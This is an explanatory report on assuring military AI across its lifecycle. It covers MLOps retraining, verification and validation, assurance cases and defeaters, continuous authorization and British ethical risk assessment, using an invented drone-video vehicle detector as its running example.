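# Lifecycle Assurance for Military AI: Ethical Risk Assessment, Continuous Validation and MLOps

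## How military AI is built, updated and approved

Lifecycle assurance for military AI means establishing justified confidence that an AI system will do its job within a defined scope of use and without unacceptable risk, and keeping that confidence justified as the system changes. Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from personnel administration to target recognition. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government now also calls the Department of War) counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress.

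Developers increasingly build military AI in a pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that turns code and data into a released model, and they keep releasing new versions while the system is in service. This method came from commercial software. Military approval processes were developed for aircraft and missiles, where testers examine a finished design that changes slowly afterwards. Much of the difficulty in assuring military AI comes from adapting those processes to software that keeps changing.

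The example used throughout is an invented detector that draws boxes around military vehicles in drone video. A human analyst checks the boxes and decides what to report, and the developers retrain the detector every month on new footage. Its closest real counterpart is Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017. According to GAO, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The detector is not an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon defines as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. But the detector's errors can still contribute to a death. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes a nearly identical case in which a model mislabels an object because nothing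 like it appeared in training, and the wrong label is then used in a targeting decision.

### The model, ordinary software and the surrounding system

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. In dependable systems, they also record how each requirement on the whole system leads to a requirement on the software, then to a detailed statement of how the software will meet it, then to the code and its tests. An inspector can follow this chain in either direction. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), describes the chain and notes that machine learning often breaks it at the detailed statement of how the software will meet its requirements.

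Developers train the vehicle detector on many labelled examples instead of writing code that states what a tank looks like, so the data does part of the job of a written specification. They choose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and an algorithm alters those values until the function's output agrees with the labels. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The individual values seldom have a meaning that a person could check, so the Ministry of Defence requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

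Expert systems and other AI programs that follow human-written rules do not raise this problem. For testing purposes, the Department of Defense describes them as "just software", and standard methods apply.

A model is also only one component of a system. The detector works with a camera, an aircraft, a radio link, a display, an analyst and standing orders, and testing the model alone can make the system seem better or worse than it is. The Ministry of Defence points out that some systems tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result stays acceptable. An analyst who watches a truck cross fifty frames of video loses little when the detector misses it in three. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) warns that a platform may work on its own but fail at the system level, because some behaviour arises only when parts interact. For example, the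 detector might score well on stored footage but badly on the same footage after a radio link has compressed it. The Department of Defense therefore expects testers to assess the model as a component and then inside the system, moving from digital simulation through test benches with real hardware to prototype and pre-production equipment.

### What DevOps, DevSecOps and MLOps each add

DevOps combines software development and operation in one largely automated cycle of building, testing, releasing and monitoring. *Machine Learning Operations* (2024), a survey of the research, identifies two practices as the core of DevOps. In continuous integration, programmers merge their code frequently. In continuous delivery, a new version is always ready for testing and release.

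DevSecOps puts security checks into every stage of that cycle instead of leaving them to the end. For the Pentagon, it also changes how software gets permission to run on defence networks. The Department of Defense describes a move from a risk assessment at one point in time to continuous authorization. Much of the work falls to "software factories", the department's name for the people, tools and processes that together keep delivering software to a particular group of users. This authorization concerns cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that the detector can find vehicles. Showing that requires functional tests, which the department's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) places in each phase of the cycle ("DT&E" is developmental test and evaluation). Testers also help decide in advance what counts as "done".

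MLOps extends DevOps, which automates the handling of code, to cover the data and trained models used in machine learning. *MLOps for Scarce Image Data* (2023) draws this distinction and describes a practice specific to MLOps called continuous training, in which the pipeline automatically retrains models and puts them back into service. Because the same code produces a different detector when the training footage changes, a team that stores only its code cannot reconstruct an earlier release.

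*MLOps for Scarce Image Data* describes three levels of automation. At the lowest, people carry out every step by hand and the workflow is not connected to the running system. The middle level adds continuous training and automatic checks of data and models, and the highest adds full continuous integration.

The Ministry of Defence does not require a particular lifecycle. Its concern about this one is that developers plan and code the next version while earlier versions are still being tested and monitored. This overlap creates technical debt, a gradual loss of design quality that becomes harder to repair the longer it lasts. With the monthly detector, developers would be working on May's version while analysts were still reporting faults in April's. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence (SDD), responds to this problem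 by keeping the DevOps loop but running assurance throughout it instead of at a single stage.

### One turn of the MLOps cycle

Sources divide the development cycle into different stages. *Landseer* (2026), a paper on protecting machine-learning models, has four: data processing, training, testing and deployment. The Department of Defense starts earlier, by specifying inputs, outputs and measures of success. The work on the detector is easiest to follow month by month.

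**Collecting and labelling.** Drone units send back footage, and labellers draw a box around each vehicle and name its type. The Ministry of Defence asks that such data be relevant to the intended use, complete across the expected conditions, balanced and accurate. Balanced data may need to include a rare missile launcher more often than it appears on the battlefield, or the model will not learn to recognise it. Accuracy covers both the placing of the boxes and the choice of camera, since the training footage should come from sensors like those on the aircraft that will carry the detector.

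The developers then divide the footage into portions, whose names differ between American and British usage. American testers call the portion that guides training the "validation" set and keep a separate "test" set for assessing the finished model. In British usage, developers use "test" data to check whether training has gone far enough, and a separate team uses "verification" data for an independent check. The American "validation set" has little to do with validation in the sense of judging usefulness. A reader who sees "passed on test data" in a supplier's report needs to know which convention the supplier follows.

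**Training.** The algorithm runs through the training portion repeatedly, compares the model's boxes with the labellers' and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. If this goes too far, the model can overfit, meaning it learns incidental details of the footage, perhaps the colour of the mud on one training range, and does poorly anywhere else.

**Testing.** Suppose the held-back footage contains 100 vehicles, and the detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of them around a real vehicle. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it marks, is 90/100, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 90/120, or 75%. Engineers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

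F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

A single number of this kind doesn't show how different errors should be weighed, although a missed launcher and a false alarm over a tractor have very different consequences. It also doesn't show where the errors fall. A model with 90% recall could still have missed all ten of the vehicles that were under camouflage netting. The Department of Defense therefore advises measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance, with testers actively searching for inputs that make the model fail.

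**Packaging and release.** The developers bundle the model with the software that runs it and its documentation. A model card lists the model's type, intended uses and known shortcomings, and a data card describes where the training data came from and how the team processed that data. The package then reaches a release gate, where it must meet stated conditions before it can move further through the pipeline. After a version passes the gate, the Department of Defense suggests fielding it in phases, for instance to a few selected users first.

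**Monitoring and retraining.** The Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of both the operating environment and the model's performance while the system is in service. As new footage accumulates, retraining can be triggered by a scheduled date, a particular event, or a fall in measured performance below a set threshold (*An Analysis of MLOps Architectures*, 2024). The vehicle detector is retrained on a schedule, which is simple to run, but the enemy may change camouflage between retraining dates. Each retrained version must be tested on what the model could already do as well as on what it has newly learned, because a model can lose an old skill while acquiring another.

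### Verification, validation, assurance and the operating domain

Suppose the contract's one requirement is that the detector mark at least 90% of military vehicles in daylight video taken from a drone below 3,000 metres over temperate farmland.

The daylight, altitude and terrain in that sentence are part of the detector's operating domain (also called its "operational design domain"), which is the set of conditions and uses for which its makers designed and tested it. Snow is outside that domain, and so is using the detector's boxes to steer a missile instead of to prompt an analyst, even in daylight over the intended terrain.

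Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. The detector with a recall of 90% passes, provided the test footage covers the domain properly. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. The same detector could fail validation because one in four of its boxes is wrong. Analysts might spend so long dismissing tractors that they report fewer real vehicles than they did without help. The developers would then have met an inadequate specification, because the contract set no requirement for precision. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the two checks with the engineers' old questions, "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing". Assaad and Hepworth add that, in practice, verification is often internal to the developer, whereas validation often involves acceptance by people outside.

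Assurance means justified confidence. Both kinds of check are meant to support it, along with records of the data, the design and the known risks. It always applies to a particular scope, so good evidence about farmland in June gives little assurance about a snowfield in January. The Ministry of Defence does, however, require developers to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the domain. The detector, for example, might show the analyst a warning instead of high-confidence boxes. The confidence required depends on how heavily people rely on the output, so a tool that prompts an analyst needs less than one that cues a weapon.

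The Ministry of Defence treats the monitoring phase of MLOps as continual validation in the context of use. Continuous validation in this sense means repeatedly checking whether a system is useful throughout its service, using operational data and new tests.

### From one acceptance test to repeated release

The US Air Force has traditionally tested new aircraft in two separate phases, according to the National Academies. Developmental testing checks whether the design meets its technical specification and contract. Operational testing then has representative crews operate the aircraft in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. An aircraft that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, while one that passes may enter service. The Air Force later declares "full operational capability", which marks the end of the system's testing and development, often several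 years after the first units can use the aircraft effectively.

Testers of military systems can never try every condition, so they choose a set of test points and assume that performance varies smoothly between them. This assumption is usually sound for aircraft, and engineers can use physics to identify the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for machine learning. A detector that finds trucks at noon and at dusk might miss them at four in the afternoon because of the angle of the shadows, and the usual statistical test designs tend to make it look more predictable than it is. This is the main reason the Department of Defense concluded that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible" for many AI components.

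Retraining also complicates testing, because the version in use soon differs from the one that passed the test. If three years separate first use from full operational capability, a detector retrained monthly will go through 36 versions in that time. The Department of Defense calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and concludes that an evaluation must hold for conditions, and even versions, that nobody tested.

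The National Academies conclude that the established processes fail when testers apply them to AI. That seems too sweeping for some systems. Freezing the detector after its acceptance test would remove the problem of changing versions, but the gaps between test points would remain. The frozen model would also become outdated, because, according to the National Academies, fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data.

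The Pentagon still uses operational testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, sets procedures specifically for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the place of such a test in a system's life has changed. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, urge the department to treat testing as a process that begins with the lifecycle rather than as a single event. Testing also has to continue after fielding, so in its guidance the department now expects programmes to keep and fund test teams and facilities that they would normally run down once equipment is in service.

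### The main policies

The Secretary of Defense adopted the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. Two of the principles are that AI should be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology and how it was developed, and governable, meaning that forces can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles and set out six "foundational tenets" for implementing them, under the name Responsible AI. In 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and, according to GAO, assigned these to offices across the department.

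Britain published its policy, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", in 2022 as well. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936, whose current text dates from November 2024, turned these into directions that defence staff must follow, including a duty to assess ethical risk. The Ministry of Defence's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

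## The assurance case and the evidence a pipeline can supply

The policies described above set requirements for defence AI systems, and somebody then has to show that a particular system meets them. They usually do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Engineers already write such cases for autonomous vehicles and medical devices. For the vehicle detector, though, a team might spend months on a case for a model that the developers will replace in four weeks, so it matters how much of the case the pipeline can rebuild automatically.

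### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the detector marks at least 90% of military vehicles in its operating domain". The evidence might be the test described earlier, in which the detector marked 90 of the 100 vehicles in held-back footage. The argument is the reasoning that connects that result to the claim. It would have to establish that the footage resembles what the drones will send back, that the labellers found every vehicle in it, and that the model on the aircraft is the one the team tested.

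Any of these steps may be wrong. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or the argument behind it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the drone may meet unexpected turbulence higher up. Hazard analysis looks for events that could cause harm, whereas a search for defeaters looks for weaknesses in the reasoning, such as a mistaken assumption or a gap in the evidence.

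The detector's 90% score has at least two defeaters. The first is that the test was small. A detector that finds only 85% of vehicles would still score 90% or better on a sample of 100 about one time in ten, and the 95% confidence interval around the result is roughly 82% to 95%. Both figures assume 100 independent sightings, so the uncertainty is greater if the footage shows twenty trucks filmed five times each.

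The second defeater is that the labels may be incomplete. If the labellers couldn't see vehicles under camouflage netting, those vehicles would be missing from the labels, and measured recall would stay at 90% however many netted launchers the detector missed.

A test report would give the score and the test conditions. A compliance checklist would confirm that the team held back some footage, ran the test and filed a model card. Both documents could be accurate even if the claim was false. An assurance case uses them as evidence and adds the reasoning that links them to the claim, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

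Gohar and colleagues warn that unaddressed defeaters lead to unwarranted confidence, and that poor records make it possible to game an audit. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater, and arranged them on a card under the headings who, what, when, where, why and how. For the netting problem, the card might record that an image analyst raised it while reviewing April's version, that it applies to tree lines in summer, and that the team answered it by filming vehicles at known positions under nets. It would also state what would reopen the question, such as a new type of net. Gohar and colleagues want rejected objections kept too, because a later reviewer can learn from them. Their two case studies show that people can fill in the cards for different kinds of system, but they leave to future work the user studies needed to test whether reviewers who use the cards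 catch more faults.

### The Pentagon framework of 2025

Staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory have proposed a way to organise assurance cases for defence AI. Their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), criticises the present arrangements, in which separate offices review safety, cybersecurity, performance and ethics, each with its own vocabulary and criteria. Penetration testers might look for familiar software weaknesses but never try altering an image so that the model misreads it. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without learning that an altered image could make the robot move dangerously. Both offices could therefore approve the system without finding the weakness. Developers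 may also have to rerun tests or write slightly different reports for each office.

The proposed remedy is a single argument that draws on all of this work. Every programme has to support the same top-level claim, that the system, used within its defined scope, will do what it is meant to do throughout its life without introducing unacceptable risk. "Risk" combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, as in the Pentagon's existing safety standard. "Harm" includes adverse effects on society and the mission's outcome, as well as injury and damage. It therefore counts as harm if the detector misses a launcher or labels a tractor as a tank.

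The work falls into three phases, and teams can move back and forth between them.

**Preparing for assurance.** The team starts with a mission need and an existing or proposed system. It documents the system, sets out claims about it and plans how to support them. The documentation has to cover foreseeable misuse, such as a unit using the detector's bounding boxes to steer missiles. The team breaks the top-level claim into narrower ones and decides what kinds of evidence will count and how reviewers will accept the case. Before anyone fields the system, the team also writes down how it will monitor performance, control modifications and respond to incidents.

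**Establishing assurance.** The team assesses the system, fixes what it finds, checks the fixes and submits the case for review, repeating the cycle until stakeholders accept the top-level case. Assessment here includes audits, surveys, inspections and simulations as well as tests. The team uses early assessments to look for hazards and shape the design, and later ones to examine the system in realistic conditions. The phase produces an approved plan, the completed assurance cases and a system that counts as "assured".

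**Maintaining assurance.** Once the system is in service, the team monitors it, collects complaints and incident reports, controls versions and keeps users informed. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears. The plan has to cover modifications, including retraining. This phase mostly produces records and revisions, and a bad finding sends the team back to an earlier phase. Unlike a certificate issued at acceptance, assurance lasts only while this work continues.

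Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, but a system becomes "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence and accept the case. Two groups of officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same result of 90 out of 100 if one group is too easily satisfied.

The framework would not settle that disagreement. It sets no threshold for performance or risk, prescribes no method of risk assessment or testing, and assigns no roles. For the detector, it doesn't determine whether 90% recall is enough, how many vehicles the test needs or who signs. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately left these matters open so that programmes could fit existing safety and security standards into the argument instead of duplicating them. That seems reasonable for a department whose AI ranges from personnel software to targeting aids, but it means two programmes could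 both follow the framework and accept very different risks.

The published account of the framework also contains no worked case for a real system. Its developers say that practical use will need more detail on the steps, and they suggest templates, examples and a database of common AI hazards. They expect the framework to speed up fielding, mainly by making requirements clear and consistent, but it leaves open how good a system must be to be acceptable.

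### A small case for the vehicle detector

The top-level claim for the detector might read: "When used within its operating domain, the detector helps trained analysts find military vehicles without unacceptable risk." The table breaks this into narrower claims and separates the work the pipeline can repeat each month from the work people have to do.

| Claim | Evidence | What the pipeline can repeat | What people have to do |
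|---|---|---|---|
| The detector marks at least 90% of vehicles in its domain | Recall on labelled test footage | The test, and a comparison with last month's result | Collect and label new footage, and judge whether it resembles the battlefield |
| False boxes do not make analysts less effective | Precision, and a trial with analysts | The precision calculation | The trial |
| The display warns when footage falls outside the domain | Tests on snow, night and high-altitude video | The tests | Think of conditions that nobody has listed |
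| The model on the aircraft is the one the team tested | Digital fingerprints of the model, code and data | The comparison of fingerprints | Investigate any mismatch |
| The model works on the aircraft's computer as it did in development | Tests on the aircraft's hardware | The tests, if a copy of the hardware is connected to the pipeline | Look for differences between the copy and the aircraft |
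| The remaining risk is acceptable | Hazard analysis and a signed decision | The assembly of the file | Decide and sign, at a level of seniority that depends on the ethical risk |

The pipeline is best at supporting the fourth claim. Comparing fingerprints by hand is tedious and error-prone, while an automatic check gives a definite answer for every file. Automation also suits regression tests, which check whether a new version can still do what the old one did.

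A pipeline can rerun the recall test for the first claim in minutes, but the monthly results become less informative if the test footage never changes. Developers see the scores and keep the changes that raise them, so after a year they may have fitted the detector to the test footage without training on it. The footage also becomes less representative as the battlefield changes. New footage solves both problems, but somebody has to obtain it and label it by drawing boxes, so the speed of labelling limits how quickly this evidence arrives.

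The hardware claim is in the table because a model often changes before it is installed on the aircraft. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by a working group from ministries, industry and universities, divides development between a host platform, such as a computing cluster, and the target platform in the vehicle. It also treats the model and the processing immediately before and after it as a single unit for testing. Engineers may have to shrink the model to fit the target's smaller computer, by removing some of its parameters or storing them less precisely, and its outputs can then differ from those of the version they trained. A score from the cluster is therefore evidence about the version tested there, and the assurance case needs a further test, or a good argument, to show that the result holds on the aircraft.

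The analyst trial is the hardest item to fit into a monthly schedule. Analysts who have learned where April's version tends to fail may trust May's version where they shouldn't. The British Ministry of Defence requires projects to involve users in testing after software updates and after retraining, so a fully automatic monthly release would break that rule even if it passed every technical check. The rule doesn't specify how much involvement is required, so having two analysts work through an afternoon of footage might be enough for a minor update.

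### Why requirements cannot be traced into the model

The case for the detector relies heavily on tests because the developers can't rely on inspecting the model. They can still trace requirements to code in the ordinary software around the model. For example, the requirement to warn analysts about footage taken above 3,000 metres leads to a high-level software requirement for an altitude warning. That leads to a low-level requirement to compare the altimeter reading with 3,000, then to a line of code, then to tests at 2,999 and 3,001 metres. Code without a requirement, or a requirement without code, is a fault that an inspector can find.

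The requirement to find 90% of vehicles also has a high-level form, but training replaces the low-level form. An inspector can't identify the parameters that implement "military vehicles" and check that they are correct, then do the same for "temperate farmland".

JSP 936 deals with this by splitting the requirements into two kinds. Where engineers can break a requirement down in the ordinary way, as with the altitude warning, the Ministry of Defence expects them to document and trace it as usual. For learned behaviour, where the training algorithm and data have to do the breaking down, the high-level requirement must clearly describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed. "Temperate farmland" would become a specification of how much footage the team needs from each season, at which sun angles and over which crops. The Ministry also asks developers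 to plan for sparse or missing data and to explain how they will keep the verification data independent enough to trust.

So a trace still exists, but it leads to the data instead of the code. It can show that the team gave the algorithm suitable training data but not what the algorithm learned from it, so the assurance case also needs tests of behaviour.

Hazard analysis fills part of the gap. The Ministry of Defence requires developers to look for hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and to report new ones to the engineers responsible for whole-system safety. If the training footage contains almost no vehicles under camouflage nets, those engineers might require analysts to search tree lines by eye. Someone is then responsible for the weakness and has a way to counter it, even though nobody can locate it inside the model.

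The directive says that the broken trace makes it difficult to ensure that the software has met the system's requirements. It defines "assurance risk" as the risk that the assurance process itself falls short. Major and higher-risk systems need a recorded argument for using AI instead of another approach. The department must not use AI for an application if the assurance risk is too great.

Developers may also argue by comparison. The Ministry of Defence accepts that where AI replaces older technology or a human decision, a case may be able to show that the specific risk is no greater than before. For the detector, this would mean comparing analysts who use it with analysts who work unaided. Developers could make this comparison without explaining how the model works internally, but they would need a record of how often unaided analysts missed vehicles, which a unit won't have if it never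 measured its own mistakes.

### Keeping the case current

An assurance case written for a detector in April can be out of date in May even if every statement in it is true. One remedy is a dynamic safety case, in which the team links claims to information from testing and service and revises its confidence as that information changes. In its simplest form, the team labels each piece of evidence with its date, the model and data versions, and the conditions in which it was obtained.

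Suppose the team ran its analyst trial in January and retrains the detector in May. The pipeline replaces the old recall figure with a new one, but the file still contains the January trial, which was run on a model that has since been replaced. The labels make the mismatch visible, so the team can repeat the trial or add an argument that the new version makes similar mistakes at a similar rate. Without labels, a reviewer could easily assume the whole file describes one system, when its evidence comes from two versions.

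Defeaters need the same treatment. Gohar and colleagues recommend linking each one to the version and stage of development in which it was found, and recording what should prompt the team to review it. They also point out that existing continuous assurance systems update a case when monitoring sets off a predefined trigger, so they can miss changes of context that nobody anticipated. For example, the trigger might be a fall in the detector's average confidence. If the enemy starts using inflatable tanks and the detector marks them with high confidence, the average could rise instead.

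*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), the white paper discussed earlier, is more ambitious. It notes that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the software on them may need to change within days or hours. Traditional certification, a long audit of a finished product, is too slow for this. The paper proposes that pipelines generate assurance evidence as part of ordinary engineering work, and that certification become incremental, so that a change to one module reopens only the parts of the argument that depend on it.

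For this, engineers have to keep detailed records linking requirements, designs, code, simulation models, test results and claims, so that when one changes, software can list the claims that may be affected and retrieve their evidence. If the detector's team replaced the radio link, the list would include the claim about performance on compressed video but not the one about the origin of the training data. People still make the decision, partly because somebody has to be accountable and liable for it.

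Incremental certification should work well for the radio link, which has a defined interface with everything else. Retraining is more difficult because it can alter every parameter in the model, so it might affect any claim about what the detector recognises, including claims about vehicles that the new footage doesn't show. The team can still avoid re-examining the display, the aircraft and the security controls. But the model has no modules to separate, so the team may have to re-examine every claim about it. The method therefore saves the least work on the model, which is the part that changes most often.

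Simulation could reduce the cost of retesting. Sofia and colleagues describe automated searches that vary weather, faults and enemy behaviour to find scenarios in which a system fails. They also warn that simulated sensors and surroundings differ from real ones, so engineers have to keep comparing the two. The white paper schedules a demonstration of incremental certification for 2027 to 2029 and validation of the full loop under realistic operating conditions for 2029 to 2030. It comes from fortiss, a German research institute that offers itself as a technical partner for the work. It presents the methods as proven in civilian industries but not yet under enemy attack.

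### Overnight updates and proposed pipelines

The European Defence Agency's white paper considers a case with a deadline much shorter than a month. An enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation during the night, and the detection model on a fighter aircraft stops recognising them. The developers have to retrain it before the next day's mission. Repeating the original approval process in full could take too long, and the working group says new approaches "need to be invented". These would involve the certifying authorities and set out formally how to weigh the safety of the system and its users against the importance of the mission.

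The example shows why a case can't just be cut down to fit the time available. The team would have a few hours of footage of the new camouflage, perhaps from a single place, and little of it to spare for an independent test. The old regression tests would show only whether the model could still find uncovered batteries, but the update is meant to find covered ones. A commander might still be right to use the new version, since the old one has stopped working, but the case should then describe the decision as accepting risk on limited evidence.

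The European Defence Agency also expects the balance of evidence to shift towards runtime assurance as AI makes it harder to check everything before release. Runtime assurance uses mechanisms that monitor the system while it works and intervene when something goes wrong, for example by raising an alert, switching to a backup or reducing what the system is allowed to do. For the detector, a monitor could hide the boxes when the video shows snow. This supports the claim about footage outside the domain, but does much less for the claim about recall, because when the detector misses a covered battery, the picture looks ordinary and has no box on it.

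An annex to the European Defence Agency's white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), offers a more detailed process with ten levels, from basic research at level 0 to monitoring in service at level 9, each ending with a review. The most useful material for the assurance case is at level 7, where engineers integrate the model into a military system. They define a "golden data set" for checking every new version and use metamorphic tests, which check whether the output changes as expected when the input changes in a known way. For example, if a tester turns a video frame upside down, the detector's boxes should turn with it. These tests work on unlabelled footage, so a pipeline can run them without waiting for labellers.

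The annex also requires any change to a component of the deployed version to go back to level 7 or earlier. The monthly detector would therefore repeat integration and then level 8, which includes stress tests and a period in "shadow mode", where the new version runs beside the old one without affecting operations. That might fit within a month but would not fit within a night, so the annex's process doesn't solve the white paper's own example. The white paper is also inconsistent about the threat, since another passage treats deceptions such as painting tanks pink as a remote concern while AI still lacks basic abilities. The white paper describes itself as "food for thought", and neither document reports a trial of these procedures on a working military system.

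*Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD* (Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by employees of the drone manufacturer General Atomics, comes closer to a working pipeline. ("CI/CD" stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery.) When the code changes, the proposed pipeline builds each component, tests it separately and places it in a staging environment. It then sets up a simulated mission with specified terrain, sensors and enemy forces, runs the assembled system through it and reports the results. Every log carries a version number. An assurance case could use these records directly, since they show which version faced which scenario and what it did.

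Dorn and colleagues compared how long manual and automated releases take for a simple AI behaviour that issues basic flight commands. They estimated the times by breaking each task into keystrokes, mouse movements, decisions and waits, and adding up an average time for each. By their estimate, automation replaced 10 to 15 hours of a person's time per release with two to three hours of computing time, a reduction of about 80 to 90%. They also claim better test coverage, but their results give times and not the number of faults that either method found. Two sentences about the savings still contain the placeholder "X%" where a figure should be. The time saved is plausible, and useful to a team that has to repeat its tests every month. However, it isn't evidence that the released model was safer, and Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that simulation doesn't capture the full unpredictability of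 real conditions.

### Approving the process instead of each release

The Pentagon already has a form of approval designed for software that changes constantly. Software on its networks needs an authority to operate, by which a senior official accepts the cybersecurity risk. Traditionally, the official grants this after reviewing a particular system, and a significant change may require another review. Under continuous authority to operate, the official approves the team's security process, and the team can then release new versions without returning for each one. A Pentagon memorandum of February 2022 made this conditional on continuous monitoring of security controls, active defence against attacks, and an approved DevSecOps design. In 2025, while the move towards continuous authorization was still under way, the department began to overhaul its wider rules for accepting cyber risk, so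 a programme should confirm which conditions now apply.

The idea could be extended to a model's behaviour. An official would approve the detector team's methods of collecting data, training, testing and monitoring, and the team would release each month's version on its own authority. The usual objection is that an inspector can work through a list of security controls, checking that the team encrypts its data, restricts access and scans its code, but no one can list all the errors a model might make. The detector might fail on a certain shade of mud or an unusual angle of shadow.

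As it stands, this objection applies equally to any large program, because nobody can list all of its vulnerabilities either. The list covers the precautions, and the official accepts that unknown flaws remain because the team has shown that it can find and repair them quickly. A similar list for a model could include independent test footage, regression tests, trials with analysts and a means of returning to the previous version. Kapusta and colleagues already make assurance depend partly on such continuing work.

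The analogy fails when the team has to find and repair the flaws. An intruder may leave traces in a log, but a missed vehicle goes unrecorded unless somebody later learns that it was there, which in a war may take weeks or never happen. Repairs are also less certain. A programmer who closes a security hole can usually identify the faulty code and test the correction, but retraining the detector to recognise covered launchers may make it worse at recognising something else.

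Process approval could still cover a good part of the monthly release. The official might approve the fingerprint checks, security scans, data handling and regression tests in advance, since the pipeline can produce that evidence every time and a failure would be obvious. The claims about recall on current footage and the analysts' performance need new evidence from outside the pipeline, and a good record with earlier versions can't replace it. If that evidence is missing one month, the team can keep the previous version in service, provided it still works, or ask for the additional risk to be accepted by someone with that authority.

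## Ethical risk assessment and where it enters the pipeline

An ethical risk assessment is a recorded judgement of whom a system could harm, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and who must approve that risk. An official needs to know who could be harmed before accepting the remaining risk of a new release. In an assurance case, the assessment supports the claim that this remaining risk is acceptable. It can also control a release gate, but only after somebody has turned its conclusions into pass-or-fail conditions for each version.

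### What safety and security assessments may miss

An ethical risk assessment starts from the people a system affects. A safety assessment usually starts from hazards, such as a part that fails or an operator who uses the system in the wrong conditions, and a security assessment starts from an attacker who might steal or corrupt the training footage. For an ethical risk assessment, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify everyone who works with the system or whom it may affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and then to judge its effect on each group. If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must do this for each one.

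Even if the vehicle detector meets its contract and nobody has tampered with it, one in four of its boxes is wrong. Those errors might fall mostly on one district where farmers drive old army lorries. An engineer who looks only at the overall error rate would see nothing unusual, but the farmers would carry most of the risk, and they have no say in whether the detector is used.

The Ministry asks teams to consider "human security", which covers physical harm, political freedom, the economy, culture, health, food, the environment and access to information. It refers to seven headings but lists these eight. Food is relevant even to a vehicle detector, because an analyst who mistakes a grain lorry for a military supply truck could contribute to destroying a town's food.

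Teams also have to check their data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm, and consider the harms of any bias they introduced on purpose. For example, the developers added extra missile launchers to the training footage, which could make the detector too likely to misclassify other long vehicles as launchers.

Safety and ethical assessments overlap, so a thorough safety assessment could find all of these problems. A separate ethical assessment is still useful because it requires the team to consider who bears the risk.

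Weapons are meant to cause some harm, but the Ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects, so it doesn't count destroying an enemy tank as a harm. The people who use AI to achieve that effect should still show that its benefits outweigh any wider damage, given what they know at the time. The ethical assessment doesn't replace legal advice, which they also need from the start of the project.

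### The British procedure

The Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project or programme. The team must reassess the risk whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. Monthly retraining changes the detector's outputs but not its scope, so someone has to judge each month whether the change is material. The directive sets no numerical test for this, which leaves a team in a hurry some room to decide that the change is immaterial.

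The team gives each use case one overall rating, considering impact and likelihood together. The rating determines who must approve the risk.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the committees that review requirements and investments |
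| Moderate or Minor | The part of the defence organisation that holds the budget, which may delegate the decision |

The rating applies to the use rather than the software, so the same detector could be rated low for counting trucks on a training range and much higher for helping to choose targets. For a similar reason, the Ministry declines to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks this is unlikely if teams follow the directive.

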